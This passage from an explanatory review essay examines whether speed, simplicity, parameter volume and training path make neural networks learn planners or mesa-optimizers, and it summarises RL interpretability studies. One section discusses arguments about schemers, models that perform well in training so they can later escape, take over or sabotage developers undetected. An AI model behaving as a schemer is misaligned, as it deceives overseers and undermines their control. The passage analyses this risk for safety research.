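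Developers can penalise computation in other ways. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* lists penalties on the size of a growing network, on the average number of computations per task, and on the depth of the network as a circuit. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes starting a network with a small number of passes and increasing the number only until it performs well. Any such limit is weaker if the system keeps a memory between episodes, because it can work out a plan once and reuse it.

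### When only speed counts

If running time is the only criterion, a lookup table replaces search, because it can store the search's results for any finite list of inputs. *Musings on the Speed Prior* says that a strong enough speed bias produces a lookup table that memorises everything. In the linear measure, this happens as λ grows and length stops mattering.

A lookup also takes time. Selecting one of 1,398,100 entries takes a circuit about 21 two-way choices in a row, whereas a circuit can tell whether a binary number of any length is odd by reading its last digit. A commenter on the essay uses this kind of example to argue that the shallowest circuit is not always a table. Large tables also do badly if we measure speed by the total number of gates, which the essay notes is itself a type of description length. These points show that a speed bias can favour direct calculation over memory,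 but not that it favours search, since reading the last digit doesn't involve comparing options.

Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. *Musings on the Speed Prior* summarises a later argument that casts doubt on this. If the task is to solve many different learning problems, the fastest circuit might have to search for a method each time. It would probably find the methods that are easiest to reach, and these tend to be simple rather than fast. For a small set of problems, it seems that a circuit already containing the right method for each would be faster still, but for a very large set, storing and selecting the methods could take longer than finding them.

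A pure speed bias would also make a system generalise badly. *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes a hypothetical model trained to predict how spheres bounce in a box, where each sphere meets only its near neighbours during training. With 100 spheres, a simple program checks all 4,950 pairs for collisions. A speed bias would favour a faster program that checks only neighbours, but this program fails as soon as the spheres mix.

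*How likely is deceptive alignment?* offers some experimental evidence for the same conclusion. As a network's size increases, its error on new data often peaks near the smallest size that fits the training data exactly. Hubinger takes this to mean that selecting the fastest model that fits would be uncompetitive. But a commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that these experiments usually vary the width of the layers, which hardly affects the number of sequential steps. The essay itself notes that models with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. The evidence against choosing the smallest network is therefore much stronger than the evidence against choosing a shallow one.

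Less extreme speed biases can still allow search. *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes the human brain as having a lot of memory and very slow serial computation, which should favour stored responses, yet people still plan.

### Bias through reward and bias independent of it

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect training. A simple algorithm may help the network earn more reward, because it leaves more weights free for other purposes. Training may also favour simple algorithms even when they earn no more reward than complex ones, perhaps because random starting weights are more likely to compute simple functions. He finds the reward explanation more convincing. He mentions evidence for a bias that doesn't depend on reward, but has not examined it in depth.

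In the formula for the probability of an agent, a bias that works through reward changes how well a solution fits, while an independent bias changes its prior weight. The two lead to different predictions when a network has spare capacity. If a table and a planner both earn full reward and the network has room for either, using fewer weights can't increase reward, so only an independent bias could favour the planner. In a network too small for the table, a bias that works through reward could be enough to favour the planner.

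We could test whether limited capacity favours planners by training networks of increasing size on the same task. If planners became rarer once the networks were large enough to store a lookup table, limited capacity had probably favoured them. If planners remained common, something else would have to be favouring them. The test would not completely isolate the effect of capacity, because changing a network's size can also change which functions its random starting weights tend to compute.

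An ordinary feedforward network performs the same number of operations on every input, whatever it has learned, so replacing a long calculation with a short one saves no time. The shorter calculation can help only by freeing layers for something else. If the network has no use for those layers, a bias towards speed would have to come from some other source.

Carlsmith also warns against calling a solution simple just because training is likely to produce it. Under that definition, "training favours simple solutions" is true whatever training does, so it can't help us predict whether training favours planners. For that, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on what training produces, such as code length in bits or number of weights.

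### Simple goals and the cost of extra reasoning

Carlsmith applies these ideas to schemers, which are models that perform well in training to gain power later. He compares them with other models that have goals, so his conclusions don't show whether training produces internal search. But the trade-off is again between a shorter description and a longer computation.

The argument that simplicity favours schemers comes from *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and others. A model that directly pursues what its developers intend has to specify that goal, which may be complicated. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal and work out from its world model how to behave in training.

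Carlsmith thinks this saves very little. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 of them, each takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to behave well in training, so a model that values honesty only has to mark that concept as its goal. A label for one of 2⁵⁰ concepts needs at most 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is one twenty-billionth of the model.

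A schemer, however, has to do extra reasoning. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and must keep checking whether it has a chance to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith imagines a feedforward model that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them to decide to do well in training. This takes about 0.1% of its computation, while scheming saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He therefore guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, but calls the calculation initial and hazy. It may not apply to models that can do this reasoning in parallel with other work or remember the decision.

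This comparison assumes that 1% of the model's computation matters roughly as much as 1% of its parameters. That could be reasonable if both matter only because they help the model earn reward, but it's much less reasonable for a bias that acts independently of reward. Under Levin's measure, going from 9,990 steps to 10,000 adds only log₂(10,000/9,990), or about 0.0014 bits, while a simpler goal might remove up to 50. Under a linear penalty, the 10 extra steps of reasoning outweigh a 50-bit reduction only if each step adds more than 5 bits.

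Saving a small share of a network's capacity can have a large effect on a solution's probability. If a prior weights programs by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is a program's length in bits, saving 50 bits multiplies the weight by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Real training may not work like this, and a spare parameter does not necessarily double the probability of a solution. Hubinger says that it matters a great deal whether the bias towards deception is ten bits or ten thousand, and that its size is currently unclear.

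A strong enough preference for simple goals could also give a model a goal unrelated to its training tasks. Carlsmith supposes that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed picture of physics. If only simplicity mattered, training might produce a hydrogen maximizer even though every task was about gold coins. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path that training takes.

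Carlsmith also considers an argument that favours specialised habits over flexible reasoning. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves the work and one who wants the pay at the end. The first might stack better, because many small tastes and habits guide the work directly. A network with well-tuned heuristics for its task might similarly outperform one that derives each action from a distant goal. He gives this argument little weight, because people also have competing needs and discount the future, and people with purely practical motives often do very well.

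All these differences may be too small to matter. For speed or simplicity to decide the outcome, training would have to be sensitive to a tenth of a percent of a model's computation or a millionth of its parameters. Carlsmith thinks these effects could easily be smaller than the effects of stopping training earlier or giving the model more room to write out its reasoning.

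## How parameter volume and the training path select solutions

Every neural network has a prior over functions, because far more settings of its weights compute some functions than others. Those functions turn up more often when the weights are set at random. The parameter volume of a behaviour is the share of weight settings that produce it. If training selects solutions in proportion to their volume, we could in principle find out whether it favours agents by measuring what share of weight settings produce them. If the outcome depends on the route training takes through the space of weights, that measurement won't be enough.

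### Gradient descent as random sampling

We could sample functions by volume simply by guessing. We draw random weights, discard the network unless it fits all the training data, and repeat until one fits. The probability of ending with a particular function f that fits is

P(f | data) = (volume of f) / (total volume of all functions that fit)

This is the earlier formula for the probability of an agent, with parameter volume as the prior weight.

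Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each step on a small random batch of examples, finds each function with nearly the same probability as guessing random weights until the network fits the training data. In their main test, networks with two hidden layers learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions fit the training data. The researchers trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one when it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

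Guessing parameters at random until a network classifies 10,000 images correctly would take far too long. The researchers instead estimated the volumes by drawing a million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide. Functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Under either method, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability, although the average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

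These few functions also generalised well. The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the Gaussian process samples 1.61%. Of all the possible functions, more than half get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. So the volume must be heavily concentrated on functions that generalise. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional and recurrent networks, for film reviews and pictures of clothing, and for several other optimizers. Changing the batch size or the optimizer had smaller effects on the probabilities.

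Their explanation is informal. Training ends at a function if the starting weights lie in the region from which gradient descent leads there. If the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the sizes of these regions probably differ similarly, and other features of the training process are too weak to reverse the order. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, which tends to produce the shapes that the most genetic sequences encode.

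If this explanation is right, the match should get worse when volumes differ less, and it did when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The trained networks also made more than twice as many test errors.

The size of the difference in volume between planners and heuristics matters as well as its direction. If planners that fit the data took up 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of heuristics that fit it, the choice of optimizer would hardly matter, but it easily could if they took up only ten times the volume. We can't get this ratio from these experiments, because they involved classifying images. They also define a function by its outputs, so a planner and a lookup table that copies it are the same function. To find out whether sampling by volume favours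 the planner or the lookup table, we would have to group the weight settings for that function by how they compute it and compare the volumes of the two groups.

### What random sampling misses

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, guessed network weights at random until the network fit the training data, and found that gradient descent adds a substantial bias of its own. Guessing limited them to tiny tasks, because a random function has a 1 in 65,536 chance of correctly sorting 16 images into two classes, and each extra image halves that chance.

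Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had earlier reported that guessed networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein reproduced this with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, where guessed networks reached 82.8% test accuracy and trained ones 83.6%. But Chiang's team had started training from unusually large weights. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is already tiny and the gradient is too small to improve the network further. With a standard, smaller range of starting weights, trained networks reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessed networks stayed about the same.

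Peleg and Hein also found that wider layers helped trained networks but made little difference to guessed ones, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. Extra layers made both kinds worse to a similar degree, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. They object to the Mingard result because its approximation requires infinitely wide layers.

The two results might both hold if volume matters more when there is more training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this with networks whose roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights could each be only +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk accepts a move from a setting with accuracies (A, Q) to one with (A′, Q′) with probability

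min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where g is the current estimate of the number of settings with those accuracies. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate and makes further visits less likely, so the walk also reaches rare combinations. The estimates settle once it visits all the combinations about equally often. The most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data is what random guessing would typically give.

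For the basic network on ten-way classification of handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The difference in accuracy generally shrank with more data across three architectures and two datasets, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce. But the difference can't be large when both accuracies are high. The random network in the table made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained one at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On pictures of clothing, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the optimizer's influence was still considerable at 600 images, and it isn't clear how far it would fade with more data.

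A weaker version of the volume claim may hold despite these results. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that training real networks probably does not sample individual weight settings in proportion to their prior probability and fit. They find it more plausible that this holds for whole regions, so that training is proportionally more likely to reach a larger region of good solutions, even if the optimizer favours some points within it.

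One method estimates the volume of the neighbourhood around a trained network by measuring how far the weights can move in random directions before the network's outputs change noticeably. For a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated chance of landing in this neighbourhood by choosing weights at random was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The negative logarithm of this probability can serve as a description length, so a behaviour with a large volume is simple in this sense. Overfitted networks had smaller volumes.

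*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise reports much smaller volumes for "poisoned" solutions, which generalise extremely badly. Volumes can differ hugely because differences in how much each weight can change multiply across weights. If one solution tolerates twice as large a change as another in each of 1,000 weights, its volume is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times as large. But the volume around one solution doesn't determine what training will find, because many small regions can have more total volume than one large region. Even if a typical planner tolerated larger changes to its weights than a typical set of heuristics, there might be so many more ways to build the heuristics that they took up more volume in total.

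### The complexity an architecture prefers

Which functions take up the most volume depends on how the network is built. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Neural Redshift* by giving untrained networks random weights and evaluating them on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting patterns in three ways: how rapidly the output varies across the grid (its frequency), the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well the list of outputs compresses.

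Networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with sine or tanh units computed much more complex functions when they were deeper or had larger weights. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network, lowered complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers in transformers do, raised complexity, and width had no effect on it.

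Teney and colleagues conclude that an architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which need not be low. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose output looked like white noise when its weights were random. Gradient descent could train this network, but it didn't generalise. With random weights, GPT-2, an early transformer language model, produced fairly repetitive sequences. Changing its units made the sequences more or less complex in much the same way as in the small networks.

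The preference also affects trained networks. In one task, a network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to tell whether their sum fell in the lower part of a repeating cycle. ReLU networks solved the version with a cycle of ten. With cycles of seven and four, where the answer changes more often, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with units other than ReLUs solved all three versions once the researchers scaled the units' inputs suitably.

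In another task, images of digits came with a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks biased toward low complexity relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate bias did best at using the digit. This suggests that architecture could affect which goal a network learns when training rewards two goals equally, as in CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level.

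Two commenters in an online discussion disagreed about what this implies for mesa-optimizers. One argued that if networks generalise well only when their preferred complexity matches the task's, training won't necessarily favour a mesa-optimizer just because it is simple. A mesa-optimizer would be a good match only if the task had similar complexity, for example because an optimizer produced the data. The other replied that the result changes almost nothing, because researchers already knew that training favours some kind of simplicity, and a preference for the simplest function that fits would still favour a general algorithm over many memorised answers.

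The second commenter is right that a task's data can take far more bits to write down than a search algorithm that solves it. But *Neural Redshift* measures how outputs vary, not program length. For example, a few lines of code can compute the cyclic sums, yet ReLU networks failed to learn the faster-changing versions. A short planning program can also compute a function that changes abruptly, because moving one wall in a maze may reverse the best first move. With an architecture biased towards smooth functions, training might therefore be more likely to find a rule such as "head towards the cheese" than a planner, even if the planner is the shorter program. The experiments didn't test this, and a network can also compute an abrupt function in many smooth steps.

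### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the balance between fit and volume changes as data accumulate. It applies to Bayesian learning, where the probability of each weight setting depends on its prior probability and how well it fits the data. For a region of weight settings around a solution, it approximates the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the region's total unnormalised probability:

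F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the solution, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by ΔF, it is more probable by a factor of e^ΔF.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume shrinks as we require a better fit. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within c of the minimum shrinks roughly as c^λ when c becomes small. For example, if moving a single weight a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w², then w can vary over a width proportional to √c, so λ is 1/2. If ten weights independently affect the loss in this way, λ is 5. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. With n examples, Bayesian learning allows an excess loss of about 1/n, so the remaining volume is about n^−λ, and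 its negative logarithm is about λ log n.

In ordinary statistical models, every parameter affects the output and λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are "singular" because many changes to their weights leave the outputs the same, so λ can be much lower.

Suppose a planner has a loss 0.001 lower than a heuristic, but a coefficient 5 higher. The planner has lower free energy when

0.001n > 5 log n

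With natural logarithms, the two sides are equal at about 55,000 examples. The switch is quite sudden:

| Examples | Planner's gain from better fit | Planner's cost in complexity | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for the heuristic |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54.1 | 60 to 1 for the heuristic |
| 60,000 | 60 | 55.0 | 150 to 1 for the planner |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1 for the planner |

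The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which could move the crossing point or change the odds near it. But as long as the planner fits better by a fixed amount per example, however small, enough data will favour it, because n grows faster than log n. If both fit equally well, as in the fixed maze, more data increases the heuristic's advantage instead. At 10,000 examples, a coefficient that is lower by 5 favours the heuristic by a factor of 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰.

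The learning coefficient depends on a program's robustness to errors as well as its length. Suppose a machine running a program misreads one symbol with a small probability ε at each reading. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the chance of a wrong answer grows in proportion to ε and the loss in proportion to ε². The symbol then adds 1/2 to the coefficient, like an ordinary weight. If the program still gives the right output after s misreadings of the symbol, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2), so tolerating one misreading reduces its contribution from 1/2 to at most 1/3. Bayesian learning can therefore favour a program that corrects errors over one that doesn't, even if both have the same length and output.

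A program can correct errors by running the same calculation several times and taking a majority vote, but this makes it slower. This kind of simplicity can therefore favour slower programs. It might also favour goal-directed behaviour, because a policy that looks at the maze after every step can recover from a wrong turn, while a stored list of moves can't. We don't know whether this benefit is large enough to favour planners. The result concerns an idealised computer, and nobody has established that neural network training has a similar bias.

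Joar Skalse, a co-author of the Mingard paper, has criticised singular learning theory as an explanation of why neural networks generalise. The theory implies that Bayesian learning favours solutions with low coefficients, but a solution's coefficient depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions. We still need to explain why the functions with low coefficients suit real problems. For example, we could wire a network to output the same patternless table for almost every setting of its weights, and that table would have a coefficient of zero even though it has no short description and no use.

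He also points out that the theory's main results concern what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity, whereas generalisation is about success with limited data. These results also describe Bayesian learning, so applying them to gradient descent relies on the disputed claim that training samples solutions roughly by volume and fit. For agents, we also lack measured values for the coefficients, and the 5 in the example above is invented. Without those values, the formula is compatible with either outcome.

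### Path dependence

Volume and free energy are properties of a solution and don't depend on how training reached it. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can substantially alter how the final model behaves on new inputs.

They describe how this could happen when a network can learn either of two early features, each leading to a different final solution that excludes the other. The feature it learns first determines the final solution. For instance, a maze-running network that quickly learned to follow walls might earn nearly full reward, leaving little gradient to build a planner. Path dependence would be low if a better solution eventually replaced both solutions, whichever feature the network had learned first.

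The hundred copies of BERT are evidence of high path dependence, because they were trained almost identically but behaved differently on sentences with subject and object swapped. Reinforcement learning often gives different results when researchers change only the random seed.

A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay gave a smaller demonstration, using a toy dataset and a network with layers of 500 neurons. Penalizing the size of the weights for the first 100 or so steps led the network to draw a different boundary between the classes than it drew without the penalty. The difference lasted at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended.

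Another commenter didn't count this as path dependence, because if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same result, the path doesn't matter in practice, even though somebody could reach the rare result on purpose. Reaching it takes only about 50 bits of deliberate selection, which an early penalty could easily supply. The disagreement is mostly about what "path dependence" means. Both meanings matter here, because variation between random runs affects how well we can predict whether a setup produces agents, and sensitivity to deliberate changes affects whether developers could steer it towards or away from them.

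There is also evidence of low path dependence. The agreement Mingard and colleagues found across optimizers is one example, though it covers only behaviour on 100 test images. Induction heads, which help language models continue a repeated sequence, form suddenly at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. When Teney and colleagues started ReLU-style architectures from weights that computed a complex function, training did not keep them on complex solutions.

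*Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, 2025) compared two training paths to the same task. In one, error on the training data and error on new data fell together. In the other, the network fitted its training data long before it generalised, a delay called grokking. The researchers trained networks both ways on three tasks: adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, recognising handwritten digits, and classifying the phases of the Ising model, a simple grid model of a magnet. Networks learned the same features on both paths, such as the energy of each snapshot in the magnet task, but some encoded these features up to ten times as efficiently as others.

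So the training path changed how the networks stored their solutions but not the features themselves. This is only weak evidence that the path wouldn't determine whether a network becomes a planner or a heuristic, because all three tasks are simple and have features that are plainly useful. A task with several very different good strategies would be a harder test, and path dependence may be much higher there.

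In 2025 experiments by Bencomo and colleagues, by contrast, tuning the starting weights greatly reduced the differences between architectures. Architecture still had some effect, since the architectures that did well from random weights also tended to benefit more from tuning. These results are consistent with those of Teney and colleagues if carefully chosen starting weights can overcome an architecture's biases but most starting weights can't.

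These findings probably have more than one explanation. Path dependence may be low for the loss a network reaches but higher for its internal representations or its behaviour on unusual inputs. It may also vary between training methods.

### Why a fixed prior can fail

A fixed prior assigns each solution one weight, which stays the same whatever happens during training. The data then change the probabilities only by Bayes' rule. If training uses two batches of examples, D₁ and D₂, the probability of a solution s is

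P(s | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(s) × P(D₁ | s) × P(D₂ | s)

The order of the batches makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in either order.

Suppose training on simple mazes and then varied ones produces a planner in 10% of runs, while training on the same mazes in reverse order produces one in 90%. The policies that plan and those that don't both fit all the data. No single prior P(s) can give both figures, whether it is based on program length, running time, parameter volume or anything else. We could use a separate prior for each order, but we would have to run the training to find each prior, and we couldn't use them to predict the results of a third order.

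A solution can also have a large volume and still be hard for training to reach. Gradient descent may never build a planner whose parts are useless on their own, but sampling weights at random can produce the complete planner in one draw. A prior based on volume would then overestimate the chance that training produces a planner. If each part were useful by itself, the prior could underestimate that chance.

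If training is highly path-dependent, we would need rules to predict which features form first, which form next given those, and so on to the end of training. These rules would be harder to work out than a prior, and it would also be harder to design a training process that strictly favours fast or short programs. But early checks would be more useful. If a network's early features usually persist, signs of a planner halfway through training are good evidence that the finished network will be one, whereas a late change like those in grokking could make the check worthless.

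## What networks trained by reinforcement learning reveal

Researchers can train small networks to play simple games, then look inside them or test them in new situations. Some of these experiments show only that training can produce a planner. To isolate inductive bias, researchers can train networks on a task consistent with several goals and test which one they learned, or they can keep the task fixed and change something about the learner, such as its starting weights or learning algorithm.

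### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the version of Sokoban that Bush and colleagues used, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The network had three recurrent layers, each run three times before every move, and it trained for 250 million moves. Guez and colleagues in 2019 and Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 had already found that networks of this kind play better with extra time to compute. That suggests the networks plan, but a network using complicated rules of thumb might also play better with extra time.

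Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that the network might store a plan as two facts about each square of the board: the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either value is "never" if the event won't happen again. An observer can fill in these facts only after watching the rest of the game, so a network that represents them in advance is predicting its own moves and their effects.

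Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained linear probes, classifiers that only take weighted sums of these numbers, to recover the two facts. Each probe had 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to memorise the answers. As a control, they trained similar probes on the network's input, a description of the board. The probes on the network's internal numbers did far better, so the network must have worked out much of the information. Probes that were also given the numbers for neighbouring squares did hardly any better, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

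Across the whole board, the recovered directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples the network extended a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and in others it replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. The researchers also made the network wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans they read from it during the wait matched its later behaviour increasingly well.

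Probes can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried changing the plans. They designed levels in which either the player or a box could take a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the network then solved by the long route. The control added random patterns of similar size.

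| Layer changed | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes and 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Random patterns diverted the player fairly often, so merely disturbing the network can change the player's route. Their success varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. But the patterns from trained probes diverted the player almost every time, with standard deviations below two points.

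To find out when the plans appeared, the researchers saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plans and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when it was made to wait five steps first. The two measures rose together, and the network reliably benefited from waiting only once its plans were well formed. Both signs of planning were present within the first fifth of training, so an early check would have detected it in this run.

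This is strong evidence that training can produce a planner, but it doesn't isolate the bias that produced it. The network's layout matches the board, and its repeated rounds of computation suit a search that extends paths one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a residual network that plays Sokoban. A residual network has no loop, so planning on a board this small doesn't seem to need one. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment, and suggest studying how architecture and environment affect whether planning emerges.

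In an earlier study, from 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead, though they did not investigate whether it had a more general ability to plan.

### Foraging in an open-ended world

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied networks that saw only a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96 world, whereas Sokoban shows the player the whole board. The networks had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and their reward depended on keeping health, food, drink and energy above half. After they ate in a place, food there ran out for a while, and every episode had a new map.

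The trained networks first explored in widening loops, then returned to places where they had found food, often by direct routes. According to a statistical model of their choices, the networks preferred patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. The weights stayed frozen during these tests, so the fixed policy could adapt to a new map only by using the network's recurrent state to keep track of what it had found there.

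The researchers call the behaviour "planning-like". It is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban interventions provide, because a network could behave this way by remembering where food is, scoring each patch by what happened there and heading for the best one, without predicting the results of different routes.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues did vary the network. One without recurrence did much worse, as did one with 64 recurrent units instead of 512. But these comparisons mostly show what the task requires, since a network with no memory can't return to food it no longer sees. Removing about 90% of the recurrent network's connections during training is closer to a test of bias, because performance stayed about the same. The smaller networks sometimes represented position in a form that was easier to read, but we can't tell from this whether they planned more or less.

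### Which goal a network learns when several fit

If a network always receives a reward for reaching a red cross, it could learn to look for red things, for crosses or for any object. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used this ambiguity to measure which goals networks tend to learn. Their networks moved around randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes and received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, and it stayed the same throughout a stage of training.

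They trained 12 networks on one object each, using PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. They then trained copies of each on a second object, which gave 96 more networks. Each stage lasted three million steps. To test a network, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 episodes. The tests added two shapes and one colour that had never been goals, which brought the total to 24 objects, or 276 pairs.

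Nothing in training determines what a network should do with two unfamiliar objects. It might have behaved erratically, or had preferences that ran in circles. Brown and Young checked this by giving each object a score and predicting

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two objects have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and if one scores 1 higher, its chance is 73%. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were left out, the predictions were right about 90% of the time. So the networks had fairly consistent preferences outside training, which is evidence of agent-like behaviour. It isn't evidence of planning, because a network that moved towards whatever most resembled its goal could also have consistent preferences.

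Shape usually mattered more than colour. A network trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The two networks had the same architecture, algorithm and reward, and colour and shape predicted the reward equally well for both, so the difference must come from how readily this kind of network learns each feature. Black was the least influential training feature, perhaps because the walls were also black.

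Earlier goals also persisted. A network trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue and diamond-shaped objects, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and produced a weaker preference for the new one than it otherwise would have. For example, a network trained on red diamonds could already do fairly well on red crosses by following red, so it learned much less about crosses.

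Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It gives every colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The modelled chance of reaching an object that is alone in the maze is e^v / (1 + e^v). Each stage of training raises the goal's value towards a fixed level, about 1.43 in their fit, which corresponds to an 81% chance. If a stage runs until it reaches that level, it changes the value of a feature f by

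(1.43 − v) × K(f, goal) / K(goal, goal)

Here v is the goal's value before the stage, and K is a fitted measure of how much training on one thing affects the value of another. For a red cross, K(goal, goal) is 12.57, of which the cross shape contributes 8.47 and red contributes 4.10, so about two thirds of the increase goes to the shape. For a red diamond, 56% of the increase goes to red.

If every value starts at zero, their fitted numbers give these results:

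| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the third row, the red cross has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 when the second stage starts. Its value has to rise by only another 0.83, and about 0.56 of that goes to the cross shape. Training on the same two tasks in the opposite order leaves crosses with more than twice the value. The trained networks showed the same kind of order effect when their two goals shared a feature, but no strong effect when the goals didn't.

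Brown and Young added 190 networks that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, and compared several models on all 298. The average prediction error (KL divergence, where zero is perfect) was 0.151 for the full model, 0.204 for one that considered only the last stage, and 0.368 for one that treated all outcomes as equally likely. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the full model's error only to 0.153, so path dependence was real in these networks but explained little of the overall variation in their preferences. When fitted only to single-stage networks, the full model predicted two-stage networks with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the model that ignored order.

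These experiments isolate inductive bias better than the planning studies do, because they test choices that the reward doesn't determine and compare the same tasks in different orders. But all the networks used the same architecture and algorithm, so the results can't show which of these made shape matter more than colour. Each training sequence also used only one random seed, so the broad patterns are more reliable than any single network's result.

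### Targets chosen by their position in the input

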